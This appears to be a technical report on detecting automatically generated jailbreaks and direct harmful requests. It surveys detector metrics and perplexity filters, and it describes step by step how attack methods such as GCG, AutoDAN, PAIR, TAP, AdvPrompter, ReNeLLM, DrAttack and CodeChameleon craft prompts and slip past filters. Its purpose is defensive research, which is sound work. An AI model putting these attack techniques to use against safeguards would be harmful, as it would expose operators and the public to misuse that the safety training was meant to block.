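# Detecting automatically generated jailbreak prompts and direct harmful requests

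## Direct requests, jailbreaks and how a detector is scored

Companies train AI chatbots to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud, malware or weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to help anyway. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, but researchers now largely use programs that search for a wording that works or have another language model write one. An operator who wants to catch misuse has to detect both direct requests and automatically generated jailbreaks, and a detector that finds nearly all of one kind can miss most of the other.

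### How a chatbot reads a prompt and refuses it

A large language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the text so far, the model computes a vector of numbers at every one of its layers. These vectors are its activations, also called hidden states. From the last of them it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The chat software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write the probability of a reply of H tokens, after a prompt of n tokens, as a product:

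$$p(x_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n})=\prod_{i=1}^{H}p(x_{n+i}\mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

The software inserts the user's words into a template before the model reads them. The developer's standing instructions come before the user's words, and a marker after them marks the start of the model's turn. An attacker who types into a chat window controls only the text between the instructions and the marker.

A language model trained only on internet text will continue a harmful request much as it continues any other text. Developers then give it safety training, often using people's ratings of sample answers, until its most likely reply to a harmful request begins with a refusal. This works fairly well against direct requests. When Zou and colleagues gave commercial models 388 harmful requests in 2023 without any attack, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% and GPT-4 with 8.0%, while two Claude models and Google's PaLM-2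 complied with none.

Refusal is a learned tendency of the same network that writes helpful answers, and rewording a harmful request can make the model more likely to answer it. Kumari, in *Explained* (2026), describes jailbreaks as exploiting the gap between two goals developers have for a model, following instructions and refusing harmful ones.

### What separates a direct request from an automated jailbreak

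A direct harmful request is a prompt that openly asks for harmful help, such as "Write a text message that looks as if a parcel company sent it, so that people give me their card details." Some papers call this a vanilla or plain prompt.

An automated jailbreak has the same goal, but a program has reworked the prompt. Typically the program tries a version, gets some signal of how close the model came to complying, changes the wording and tries again. The result may be the parcel request followed by a run of characters that no person would type, or a page of fluent prose in which the parcel message comes up as a small task inside a story. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) describes jailbreaks in general as an original harmful query plus a disguise. This description fits the story well but fits the run of characters poorly, because the characters leave the original request unchanged.

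There is also a formal definition, which Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, give as a search problem. For a harmful goal G, find any sequence of tokens P such that

$$\text{JUDGE}(\text{LLM}(P),\,G)=\text{True}$$

where JUDGE is a person or program that decides whether the model's output meets the goal. This is a sensible definition for someone who builds attacks. For someone who builds detectors it is awkward. Read literally, it covers the parcel request too, if a poorly trained model just answers it. It also leaves out every attack that fails, although an operator would surely like to know about those. A detector on the prompt needs a definition in terms of how the prompt is worded or made, whatever the model then does with it.

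### Harm and attack are different labels

Once the wording and the goal come apart, there are two things to detect. One is whether the prompt seeks something harmful, the other whether it tries to get past the model's safeguards. They cross to give four cases:

| | Plain wording | Jailbreak style |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful goal** | The parcel message, asked for openly. Harmful: yes. Attack: no. | The parcel message, after a program has reworked the request. Harmful: yes. Attack: yes. |
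| **Harmless goal** | A recipe for lentil soup. Harmful: no. Attack: no. | A recipe for lentil soup, inside an elaborate role-play about a machine that has no rules. Harmful: no. Attack: yes, going by its form. |

A plain harmful request is the hard case for an attack detector, because the correct label is "not an attack" even though the subject is harmful. An operator who uses only an attack detector therefore relies on the model to refuse such requests. The hard case for a harm detector is the role-play request for a soup recipe, which it will wrongly flag if it has learned to associate role-play wording with harm.

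For *WILDGUARD*, a project to train a moderation model, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) generated prompts in all four cells: about 16,500 plain harmful ones, 15,800 harmful ones in jailbreak style, 15,750 harmless ones in jailbreak style and 6,000 plain harmless ones. Most of the literature is less careful to separate harm from jailbreak style. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, train their detector on the labels "harmful" and "benign", so it is trained to detect harm, despite the title. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports on a classifier trained on "jailbreak" and "benign" prompts, which leaves no obvious place for a plain harmful request like the parcel one. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), a security study, uses separate detectors for jailbreak input and harmful content, but its jailbreak criterion requires an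 attempt to bypass safeguards to obtain harmful content, so a harmless request in jailbreak style, like the soup recipe, would count as a negative.

The labels are also less reliable than they look in a table. Rao and colleagues had three people label each item in their test set and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees. Agreement was 0.55 on whether the prompt was harmful, 0.50 on whether the response was harmful, and 0.72 on whether the model had refused. Refusal needs a separate label because a model can refuse a harmless question. Their example is a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which is a routine programming question. Both the correct answer and a mistaken refusal are harmless text, so labeling the response for harm does not distinguish them.

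### Where a detector can sit

An operator can run a detector on the prompt, the model's activations or the response. The choice matters because direct requests and jailbreaks differ most in the prompt and least in the response. The parcel request and its rewritten version may have almost no words in common, but if both succeed, they produce much the same fraudulent text message.

A detector that checks the prompt can stop a request before the model writes anything, but it can judge only the request's wording. A detector that checks the response can examine the harmful text itself. However, *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) notes, citing earlier work, that a jailbroken model can evade this kind of detector by encoding its answer in a form the detector does not recognise.

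Detectors that read the model's activations work between the two. The reason for trying them, given in *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026), is that the model's internal computation may retain information about malicious intent after a rewrite has removed it from the surface of the text. These detectors need access to the model's internals, which outside customers of a closed model do not have. Kumari reports that OpenAI is developing one that can interrupt a response while the model is producing it.

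A system can filter both the prompt and the response. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write such a system as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))), where P is the prompt, and argue that a jailbreak succeeds only if it passes both filters and yields a harmful answer. Most earlier evaluations tested the model without filters, so their success rates probably overstate how often attacks would succeed against a product that has them.

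### Recall, false alarms and AUC

Most detectors give each prompt a score, and the operator flags everything above some threshold. Two rates describe the result:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{harmful prompts flagged}}{\text{all harmful prompts}}\qquad\text{false-positive rate}=\frac{\text{harmless prompts flagged}}{\text{all harmless prompts}}$$

Lowering a detector's threshold raises both the share of harmful prompts it flags and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless prompts it flags. For an attack detector, the same measures apply to attack and non-attack prompts. The threshold is usually chosen by scoring a set of harmless prompts and setting it so that only a tolerable share of them, such as 5%, score above it. This works only as well as those prompts resemble real ones. Tehabsim and colleagues used tidy, curated instructions to set a 5% threshold for MTK, a detector that compares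 a prompt's activations with stored harmful and harmless examples. On prompts from real chatbot users, the false-positive rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model.

Many papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC). This is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

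A detector can have a high AUC and still miss every attack at a low false-positive rate. Suppose every attack prompt scores above 94% of harmless prompts and below the other 6%. The AUC is 0.94, but a threshold that flags only 5% of harmless prompts is above every attack's score, so recall is zero. Tehabsim and colleagues found a similar case. Against one family of attacks that append a string to the request, MTK on the Llama-2 model had an AUC of 0.942 but a recall of only 11.4% with the threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate. When the actual false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, recall rose to 100%. At a stricter 1% setting, none of the activation- and gradient-based detectors they tested averaged more than 41.6% recall over twelve attack families, though average AUCs reached 0.962. The attacks were published prompts that nobody had adjusted to avoid detection.

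### Why rare harm makes for mostly false alarms

Even a 1% false-positive rate is high if harmful prompts are rare. If 100 of 1,000,000 prompts are harmful, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 90 harmful prompts and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, there are still about 1,000 false alarms, and about one alarm in twelve is real. True and false alarms are roughly equal in number only when the rate is near 0.01%.

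Better recall hardly helps, because catching all 100 harmful prompts instead of 90 would add only ten true alarms to ten thousand others. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that watches computer systems for break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor.

The AUC does not reflect any of this, because it does not depend on how common harm is. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) covers a related problem, detecting AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector in the paper had an AUC of 0.879, but it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of the traffic, a far higher share than in the example above. The proportion of alerts that were real fell from 11.7% when all the harmless traffic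 was ordinary to 3.9% when all of it was chosen to be confusing.

A false alarm does much less harm if it sends a user's request to a slower second check than if it blocks the request. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) points out that an operator can also confine checks to high-stakes moments, where attacks make up a larger share of traffic.

### Attack success rate

Attack success rate, the share of attempts that end in a harmful answer, measures an attack rather than a detector. The figure can vary greatly depending on who or what judges the answers. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 prompts and responses. A simple judge that looks for set phrases wrongly marked 64.2% of the harmless cases as successful jailbreaks. An early version of Llama Guard, a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, missed 60.9%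 of the actual jailbreaks. The best judge, a general-purpose Llama-3 model with 70 billion parameters, agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time.

The standard for success varies too. Mazeika and colleagues count an answer as a success if the model clearly attempted the task, even if its code would not run, because they want to measure safeguards separately from skill. That is reasonable, but such a success may be of no use to a criminal. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that the HarmBench judge had marked as harmful, only 3 met a stricter test of actionable harm. A detector's recall on attack prompts is therefore not the share of harm it prevents, since many of the prompts it flags would not have produced a usable answer.

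### What the common test sets contain

Three collections of harmful requests are used often in this literature. Zou and colleagues built AdvBench, which has 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce and 500 harmful behaviours written as instructions. Later work, including that of Tehabsim and colleagues, uses 520 instructions. HarmBench has 510 behaviours: 200 standard ones modelled on earlier sets such as AdvBench, 100 that ask for copyrighted text, 100 that come with a passage of context and 110 that come with an image. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful behaviours: 18 from AdvBench, 27 from HarmBench and a related competition, and 55 new ones. Because the sets overlap, when a detector is trained on one and tested on another, some of the test requests may also be in its training data.

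In all three, the instructions are direct requests until someone applies an attack. HarmBench includes a baseline named Direct Request, which sends the behaviours to the model unaltered. A recall figure on HarmBench therefore means little unless one knows which attack, if any, was used. The wording also tends to be blunt. Mazeika and colleagues say that these requests often suggest malicious intent, and they removed behaviours that people might plausibly want for innocent reasons. Real users with bad aims may make their intent less obvious, so recall on the unaltered requests is probably higher than it would be on theirs.

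JailbreakBench adds 100 harmless requests matched to the harmful ones by topic. For instance, it pairs a request to plan a fake charity with a question about businesses that have misused donations. These pairs expose detectors that react to keywords. The harmless requests are all in plain wording, though, so the benchmark still lacks harmless requests written like jailbreaks, such as the soup recipe in its role-play. If a researcher turns only the harmful requests into jailbreaks, the test contains harmful requests in strange wording and harmless requests in plain wording, and a detector of strange wording can score as well on it as a detector of harm.

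## How automated methods write jailbreak prompts

*Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 129 papers, describes the automated writing of jailbreaks as a search with three parts: the texts the program may try, the goal it scores them against, and how it moves from one text to the next. These choices largely determine the text a detector receives. A program that may only add words to a request leaves the request itself readable, and one whose scoring ignores readability tends to produce gibberish.

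The program also needs feedback from a model, and how much it gets depends on the attacker's access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights, as anyone can with an open model, and can compute gradients, which estimate how a small change to the input would change the output. With grey-box access, the weights are secret but the interface returns token probabilities. With black-box access, the attacker gets only text, as an ordinary chatbot customer does.

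When a program has to query the chatbot itself to search for a jailbreak prompt, the failed attempts appear in the logs of the company that runs the chatbot. If the attacker instead runs the search on a private copy of an open model, the company receives only the finished prompt.

### GCG and the agreeing first phrase

Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) in July 2023, and later papers routinely use it as a baseline. GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and searches for a string of tokens, called an adversarial suffix, to add after it.

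The obvious goal for such a search would be a suffix that makes one particular harmful answer likely. Zou and colleagues decided against this because a request has many possible answers, and because a suffix tuned to one answer would be of no use for other requests. Their program instead raises the probability that the reply opens by agreeing and repeating the request. For the parcel request, that would be a phrase announcing that the text message follows. In symbols, the program solves

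$$\min_{x_{\mathcal I}}\ \mathcal L(x_{1:n}),\qquad \mathcal L(x_{1:n})=-\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n})$$

Here $x_{1:n}$ is the whole prompt as the model reads it, $\mathcal I$ marks the positions of the suffix within it, and $x^{\star}$ is the agreeing phrase, $H$ tokens long. The loss $\mathcal L$ is low when the phrase is likely. It is about 13.8 if the model would open with the phrase one time in a million, and about 0.7 if it would do so half the time. The program can change only the suffix, and it searches for the one with the lowest loss.

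The phrase has to repeat the request because a suffix could get a bare word of agreement by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke instead. The opening is thought to matter so much because a model that has begun to agree will usually continue. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CodeChameleon*, tested this on three sizes of Llama-2, an open model from Meta, by writing the start of the reply themselves, in agreement with the request. The models went on to produce harmful content in 88% to 99% of cases.

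Finding the suffix is difficult because tokens come from a fixed list, so the program cannot adjust one in small steps. GCG uses gradients to estimate which replacements of a single token would lower the loss, computes the actual loss for a sample of the promising ones, keeps the best, and repeats the process. An older method, AutoPrompt, works similarly but chooses in advance which position to change. This difference had a large effect. When the task was to make the open model Vicuna reproduce specified harmful strings, AutoPrompt succeeded 25% of the time and GCG 88%.

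The program can also add up the losses for many requests and several open models to find one suffix that works for most of them. An attacker can then paste this suffix into a chatbot whose weights are secret. Zou and colleagues report success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude. They suggest the attack worked well on the GPT models because Vicuna, one of the models they searched on, was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

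The loss doesn't reward readable text, and the suffix typically looks like a jumble of word fragments and punctuation. The request before it is still explicit, so a detector of harmful content receives the same text as in a direct request, followed by noise. The noise is also a signal, because a language model assigns it a very low probability. Perplexity is the usual measure of this, and it is high for nonsense and low for ordinary prose.

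### Two methods called AutoDAN

In 2023, two groups developed methods that automatically write readable jailbreak prompts, and both named their method AutoDAN. The name comes from "Do Anything Now", a well-known handwritten jailbreak that asks the model to play a character without restrictions. Lin and colleagues added suffixes to the name to distinguish such methods. This report calls the two "genetic AutoDAN" and "gradient AutoDAN" because they work quite differently.

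*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses a genetic search. It starts from a handwritten jailbreak and has a language model reword it into a set of variants. The program scores each variant with the same loss as GCG. It carries the best into the next round unchanged and swaps sentences between others. It also takes words that appear in high-scoring prompts and substitutes them for near-synonyms in other prompts. The search stops when the target model's reply contains no words from a list of refusal words, or after a set number of rounds.

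This method needs the model's probability for a chosen reply but no gradients. In practice, attackers run it on an open model and then use the resulting prompt on closed ones. The prompt is a long, readable passage with the harmful request attached. It differs from a direct request mainly in its length and in how little of it concerns the request itself. Because the text is derived from a handwritten jailbreak, it should also resemble prompts that a detector has already processed. However, relying on this resemblance could flag harmless prompts, since the role-play request for a soup recipe shares it.

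The gradient method comes from Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*. It writes a suffix from left to right, one token at a time, much as a chatbot writes a reply. For each candidate token t it computes

$$w\,\log p(\text{agreeing phrase}\mid\text{text so far},\,t)\;+\;\log p(t\mid\text{text so far})$$

The first term is GCG's objective. The second is high when t is a natural next token, and the weight w sets the balance between them. Zhu and colleagues use the word "by" as an example. Many words can follow it, so the second term is similar for all of them and the program can pick one that helps the attack. After "by inject", almost the only readable continuation is "ing", so the second term determines the choice.

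Like GCG, this method needs the weights of some model and leaves the request intact. The suffix reads as ordinary prose, and because the second term rewards likely text, the attack directly counters any filter that looks for unlikely text. Zhu and colleagues found that the suffixes used strategies familiar from handwritten jailbreaks, although the program had started from scratch. If that holds generally, a classifier trained on handwritten jailbreaks may recognise some of these suffixes. The request before the suffix is a more reliable signal because it is still in plain words.

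### Attacker models that rewrite after each refusal

An attacker who has only a chat window cannot use either version of AutoDAN on the chatbot directly. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that such an attacker can use, called Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). A second language model, the attacker model, gets a harmful goal and writes a prompt. The target model replies, and a judge decides whether the reply is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the attacker model receives the prompt, the reply and the verdict, then writes a comment on what might work better and a new version of the prompt. Its instructions steer it towards logical argument, appeals to authority or role-play.

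PAIR needed far fewer queries than GCG. On Vicuna, its successful attacks took 10 queries on average, while GCG had a budget of about 256,000. PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests there, compared with 56% for GCG. Its success rate was 48% on GPT-4, but only 4% on Llama-2 and 0% on Claude 2, the models with the strongest safety training at the time.

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extends PAIR with a method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). TAP writes several variations of each prompt, rather than following a single line of revisions as PAIR does. An evaluator model drops the unpromising variations before they reach the target, scores the replies to the rest, and keeps the best prompts for the next round. On GPT-4 Turbo, success fell from 84% to 48% when the researchers limited the attacker to one variation at a time. When they turned off pruning, success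 stayed within 12 percentage points of the original rate, but the number of queries nearly doubled.

PAIR and TAP write prompts in fluent prose, with no odd tokens or fixed template. They usually place the request inside an invented situation that makes it seem reasonable, so the prompt is longer and less explicit than a direct request. A detector that looks for strange wording has little to find. A guard model such as Llama Guard has a better chance, because the target model must be able to infer what the attacker wants, and the guard model may be able to infer it too.

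The search itself leaves a trace, a series of related prompts that mostly fail. TAP's pruning makes this series shorter. PAIR sends each attempt to the target model as a new conversation, without the earlier attempts, so a detector that checks conversations one by one will miss the pattern. The operator has to link the attempts by account or by similarity.

### Models trained to write attacks

All the methods so far start a new search for each request, unless the attacker settles for one suffix for all requests. *AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a language model to write the suffix. Training alternates between two steps. First, a search takes a batch of harmful requests and finds suffixes that read naturally and make an agreeing reply likely. The researchers then train the model on those suffixes, which gives the next search a better starting point.

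The training objective is close to that of gradient AutoDAN, with one term for the agreeing phrase and one for fluency, but training needs only token probabilities from the target model. Most of the computation is done once, in advance, and the trained model then writes a suffix for a new request in one or two seconds. Paulus and colleagues give a range of 20 minutes to several hours for earlier methods.

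Each suffix is tailored to its request, and is typically a short phrase that puts the request in a respectable setting. These prompts look more like direct requests than any others in this section, because the request is intact, the text is fluent, and the prompt is only a little longer. A list of known suffixes won't help much, since every request gets a different one. A harm detector should do nearly as well on these prompts as on direct requests, unless the respectable setting misleads it.

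Defenders can also use attacks that take little compute to generate. Paulus and colleagues generated attack prompts with AdvPrompter and trained the target model to refuse them. This made the model more robust against the same attack, and it kept a high score on a general knowledge test. Developers could presumably also train a detector on these prompts, though it might recognise AdvPrompter's prompts better than attacks in general.

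### Requests nested, split or encoded

GCG, the two methods named AutoDAN, and AdvPrompter leave the harmful request in the prompt in plain words. Another group of methods splits the request into parts. These methods need only chat access to the target model, and they rely heavily on a fixed procedure and do little searching.

*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2023) introduces ReNeLLM, which first has a language model rewrite the request using a random selection of operations, such as shortening it, changing the word order, or misspelling or translating the sensitive words. ReNeLLM then places the result inside a piece of code, a table or an unfinished text, with a gap for the target model to fill. An evaluator model checks the reply, and if the attack failed, ReNeLLM starts again with another selection. The resulting prompts have misspelled or foreign words where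 the harmful terms should be, and the same three formats recur from prompt to prompt.

Between the two stages, the evaluator model also checks that the rewritten request is still harmful, and the program discards it if not. A language model has therefore already recognised the text inside the wrapper as a harmful request, so a guard model that ignores the surrounding task should be able to flag it.

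*DrAttack* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) splits a request into phrases based on its grammar. Each phrase looks fairly neutral on its own. The prompt lists the phrases under labels and uses a harmless request with the same structure to show how to reassemble and answer such a list. The program also tries synonyms for the phrases and keeps those that get an answer, which takes around 15 queries. Li and colleagues tested the idea on Llama-2 and Vicuna, whose token probabilities they could read, and found that splitting the request made the opening words of a refusal much less likely. Human evaluators judged the attack successful on GPT-4 over 80% of the time.

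A detector would receive the parcel request as a few labelled fragments beside a complete harmless example. The prompt contains no harmful request in any single sentence. A keyword list might still catch a suspicious noun, unless a synonym has replaced it. The template is probably a more reliable sign, since every prompt needs the same labels and the same kind of worked example. Mehrotra and colleagues say that template-based attacks in general are easy to detect because their form is fixed.

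CodeChameleon, by Lv and colleagues, goes furthest in disguising the request. It scrambles the order of the words or spreads them over a data structure, then embeds the result in a long block of program code with a function that undoes the scrambling. The model works out the request by reading the code, without running it. The attack uses no search loop, so it leaves no run of failed attempts in the logs. The prompt looks little like a direct request because it is long, mostly code, and contains no readable harmful sentence. However, the surrounding code is nearly the same each time.

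Lv and colleagues tested how well Llama-2 recovered the original request. Its version matched the original word for word in at most 14% of cases but had the same meaning in 86% to 97%, according to a GPT-based check. The harmful meaning is therefore present again once the model has processed the prompt, which favours detectors that use the model's activations or response. The attack was less effective than GCG on Vicuna, which Lv and colleagues attribute to Vicuna's weaker grasp of code. Guard models are often smaller than the chatbots they protect, so they may likewise fail to decode a prompt that the chatbot understands.

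The papers' success rates are a poor guide to which of these attacks is most dangerous. For GCG on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, Ding and colleagues report 40.6%, Lv and colleagues 44.3%, and the PAIR paper 2%. The three papers used different requests and judges, and probably different amounts of search.

### What researchers use in 2025 and 2026

The methods above date from 2023 and 2024, and most were built against models that companies have since replaced, but they are still the standard test material. When Xin and colleagues tested safety filters in December 2025, they used ten attacks, seven of which are described here: PAIR, TAP, genetic AutoDAN, AdvPrompter, ReNeLLM, DrAttack and CodeChameleon. They left out GCG. One of the other three, Crescendo, begins a conversation with harmless questions and escalates step by step, referring back to the model's own answers. A detector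 may not flag any single message in such a conversation.

A newer approach trains the attacker by reinforcement learning. A model writes prompts, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists several such attackers from 2025 and 2026, including Jailbreak-R1. These models learn before the attack and keep their weights fixed during it. PAIR's attacker model also keeps its weights fixed, although it can reread its failed attempts.

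Red-TTT changes the attacker model's weights during the attack. The attacker writes a group of prompts, a scorer grades the target's replies, and the program adjusts a small set of added weights before the next group. On hard requests, every early attempt fails, so a score that recorded only success or failure could not guide these adjustments. The scorer therefore also gives credit for partial progress. The program discards what the attacker has learned before each new request.

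Hu and colleagues compared this method with an attacker that had the same number of attempts but never learned. Averaged over four target models, the success rate on HarmBench requests was 72.4% with learning and 55.9% without. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the most recent of the four, the rates were 63.7% and 47.2%. PAIR and TAP reached only 18.3% and 20.7% on that model, much worse than even the attacker that never learned. Some of that gap may come from the set-up, because every method used the same fairly small attacker model, and PAIR and TAP depend on the attacker's ability to learn from a long record of failures.

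ReNeLLM worked well as a starting point in these tests, and with Red-TTT's training added it reached 95% on GPT-4.1 mini and 70.5% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Recent attacks seem to combine the families rather than replace them, so a ReNeLLM prompt from a trained attacker should still have ReNeLLM's wrapper. When the attacker writes freely, its prompts have no such wrapper to detect, and their wording may change during a single attack. A detector trained on published prompts could easily miss the later versions, though the repeated attempts would still be in the logs.

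All of this evidence is about researchers, who publish their methods and like to compare them with earlier ones. Criminals may use different methods, and the papers do not measure what they use.

### What each family looks like to a detector

A direct request is typically short, fluent and explicit, and anyone with a chat window can send one. The table compares each family with direct requests. The entries in its last column are inferences from the form of the text and how the attack works, not test results.

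| Family | Access needed | Surface form | Compared with a direct request | Signal it should trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient token search (GCG) | Weights of an open model | Plain request, then a string of odd tokens | Equally explicit, but not fluent | High perplexity; harmful content in the request |
| Genetic search (Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN) | Probability of a chosen reply | Long readable framing around a plain request | Much longer; the request is a small part | Resemblance to known jailbreaks; harmful content |
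| Gradient search with a fluency term (Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN) | Weights of an open model | Plain request, then readable prose | Equally explicit, somewhat longer | Harmful content; jailbreak-style wording |
| Attacker models (PAIR, TAP, attackers trained by reinforcement learning) | Chat window | Fluent prose with the request inside an invented situation | Longer and less explicit | Harmful intent, as read by a guard model; runs of related attempts |
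| Trained suffix writer (AdvPrompter) | Token probabilities, during training | Plain request, then a short fitting phrase | Almost the same | Harmful content |
| Rewriting and nesting (ReNeLLM) | Chat window | Altered sensitive words inside a task with a gap | Less explicit, with a wrapper | Recurring wrappers; misspelt or translated key words; harmful response |
| Splitting (DrAttack) | Chat window | Labelled fragments beside a harmless example | No harmful sentence | Repeated template; harmful response |
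| Encoding (CodeChameleon) | Chat window | Long code template with the request scrambled inside | Long, and not explicit | Repeated template; activations; harmful response |

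## The perplexity filter and optimised suffixes

A program can look for the jumble of tokens in a GCG suffix without understanding the request before it. It computes the prompt's perplexity and flags the prompt if the result is above a threshold. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, give the perplexity of a text x with t tokens as

$$\text{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right)$$

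where p is the probability that a language model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it.

Suppose the four tokens of a short message have probabilities of 1/2, 1/10, 1/5 and 1/100. Their product is 1/10,000, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 10,000, which is 10. The perplexity would be the same if each token were one of ten equally likely options. Replacing the last token with a junk token that has a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity to 100.

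Perplexity has little to do with what a text means. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives three examples, scored with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137, "This film is bad" has 237, and "This film is goodd" has 1,045. Reversing the meaning raised the score far less than a typo that didn't change the meaning.

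Text that looks strange to a person can have low perplexity. Some of the prompts that Alon and Kamfonas tested still ended in the row of exclamation marks that GCG starts its search from. These prompts had a perplexity below 18, because after a few exclamation marks a language model assigns a high probability to another.

### Why a whole-prompt score can hide a suffix

Take a prompt with 40 ordinary tokens at a perplexity of 20, followed by 20 junk tokens at 5,000. The formula averages logarithms, so the score for the whole prompt is

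$$\exp\left(\frac{40\ln 20+20\ln 5000}{60}\right)\approx 126$$

The median that Zhu and colleagues measured for normal user prompts also happens to be 126, so a filter with a threshold low enough to catch this prompt would flag about half of normal prompts. Adding more ordinary text makes the attack even harder to catch. With 400 ordinary tokens before the same suffix, the score falls to 26.

A score for the suffix alone would be 5,000, but the operator does not know where a suffix begins, or whether there is one. The solution is to score short stretches of the prompt separately and keep the highest result. Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *LatentBreak*, do this with a window of W tokens that moves through the prompt one token at a time. For a prompt x of t tokens, the score is

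$$\text{MaxPPL}_W(x)=\max_{1\le j\le t-W+1}\left(\prod_{i=j}^{j+W-1}\frac{1}{p(x_i\mid x_{<i})}\right)^{1/W}$$

The expression in brackets, with its W-th root, is the perplexity of the window starting at token j, calculated as in the four-token example.

An earlier version of the filter cuts the prompt into chunks that do not overlap. This is cruder than a sliding window because a short suffix can fall across a boundary. For example, if a ten-token suffix with perplexity 5,000 is split evenly between two ten-token chunks, and the rest of each chunk is ordinary text with perplexity 20, each chunk scores only about 316. A ten-token sliding window would at some point cover exactly the suffix and score 5,000.

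### Suffixes caught, direct requests passed

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested a perplexity filter on the whole prompt and a windowed version on chunks of ten tokens. They used five small open models and computed perplexity with the model each filter was meant to protect. They set the first filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any direct request in AdvBench, and the windowed filter's at the highest perplexity of any chunk of those requests.

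The windowed filter caught every GCG prompt. The plain filter missed 1% of them on ChatGLM and none on the other models. These are very good results for a method with no training and a single threshold.

The choice of threshold guaranteed that every direct AdvBench request passed both filters. On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary, harmless instructions, the plain filter flagged an average of 6.3% of prompts and the windowed filter 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% with ChatGLM to 16% with Guanaco. In this test, the filters were therefore less likely to flag an open request for help with a crime than an ordinary question. They measure how unusual the text is, and a harmful request such as "Write a text message that looks as if a parcel company sent it" is normal English.

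The threshold accounts for the perfect pass rate on AdvBench, but direct requests also pass filters that researchers tune in other ways. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes a filter that needs no neural network. It relies on counts of how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a collection of a trillion tokens. In its simplest form, the estimate for a token given the one before it is

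$$p(x_i\mid x_{i-1})=\frac{\text{count}(x_{i-1}\,x_i)}{\text{count}(x_{i-1})}$$

The filter computes perplexity from these estimates over windows of eight tokens, with a threshold that lets 99.9% of harmless text through. It blocked GCG in its original form, although attacks adapted to the filter could still succeed. It rejected only 1 of 300 direct requests from HarmBench.

Counting pairs lets an analyst look up which pair of tokens caused an alarm. The scores also mean the same thing whichever chatbot the filter protects, whereas a perplexity of 500 from GPT-2 is not comparable to one of 500 from Vicuna. However, the filter had high false-alarm rates in some languages, presumably because the collection contains little text in them.

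### False alarms and prompt length

Many of the harmless prompts with high perplexity are very short or contain something other than standard English. Alon and Kamfonas used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven datasets. Single words and short phrases tended to score high, especially if they included code, mathematics, misspellings or foreign words. Nearly 90% of the 1,407 GCG prompts they generated scored above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks.

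A GCG prompt consists of a full request and a long suffix, so it cannot be very short. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on the prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. The classifier can learn to flag a perplexity of 5,000 in a 60-token prompt but not in a one-word message.

They compared it with a plain threshold using the F2 score, which combines recall R with precision P, the share of flagged prompts that are really attacks:

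$$F_2=\frac{5PR}{4P+R}$$

This score gives recall more weight than precision. The best plain perplexity threshold, about 1,000, reached 87.2% on the test set, and the classifier reached 94.2%. The classifier caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts. Judging by the published scores, it raised no more than about two false alarms among some 26,000 ordinary test prompts, so using prompt length along with perplexity removed almost all the false alarms on this data.

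That estimate is probably too favourable for real traffic. All the GCG prompts came from 67 harmful requests, each with about 20 suffixes, so some requests probably appeared in both the training and test sets. Alon and Kamfonas say that data closer to the full range of real conversations would be better.

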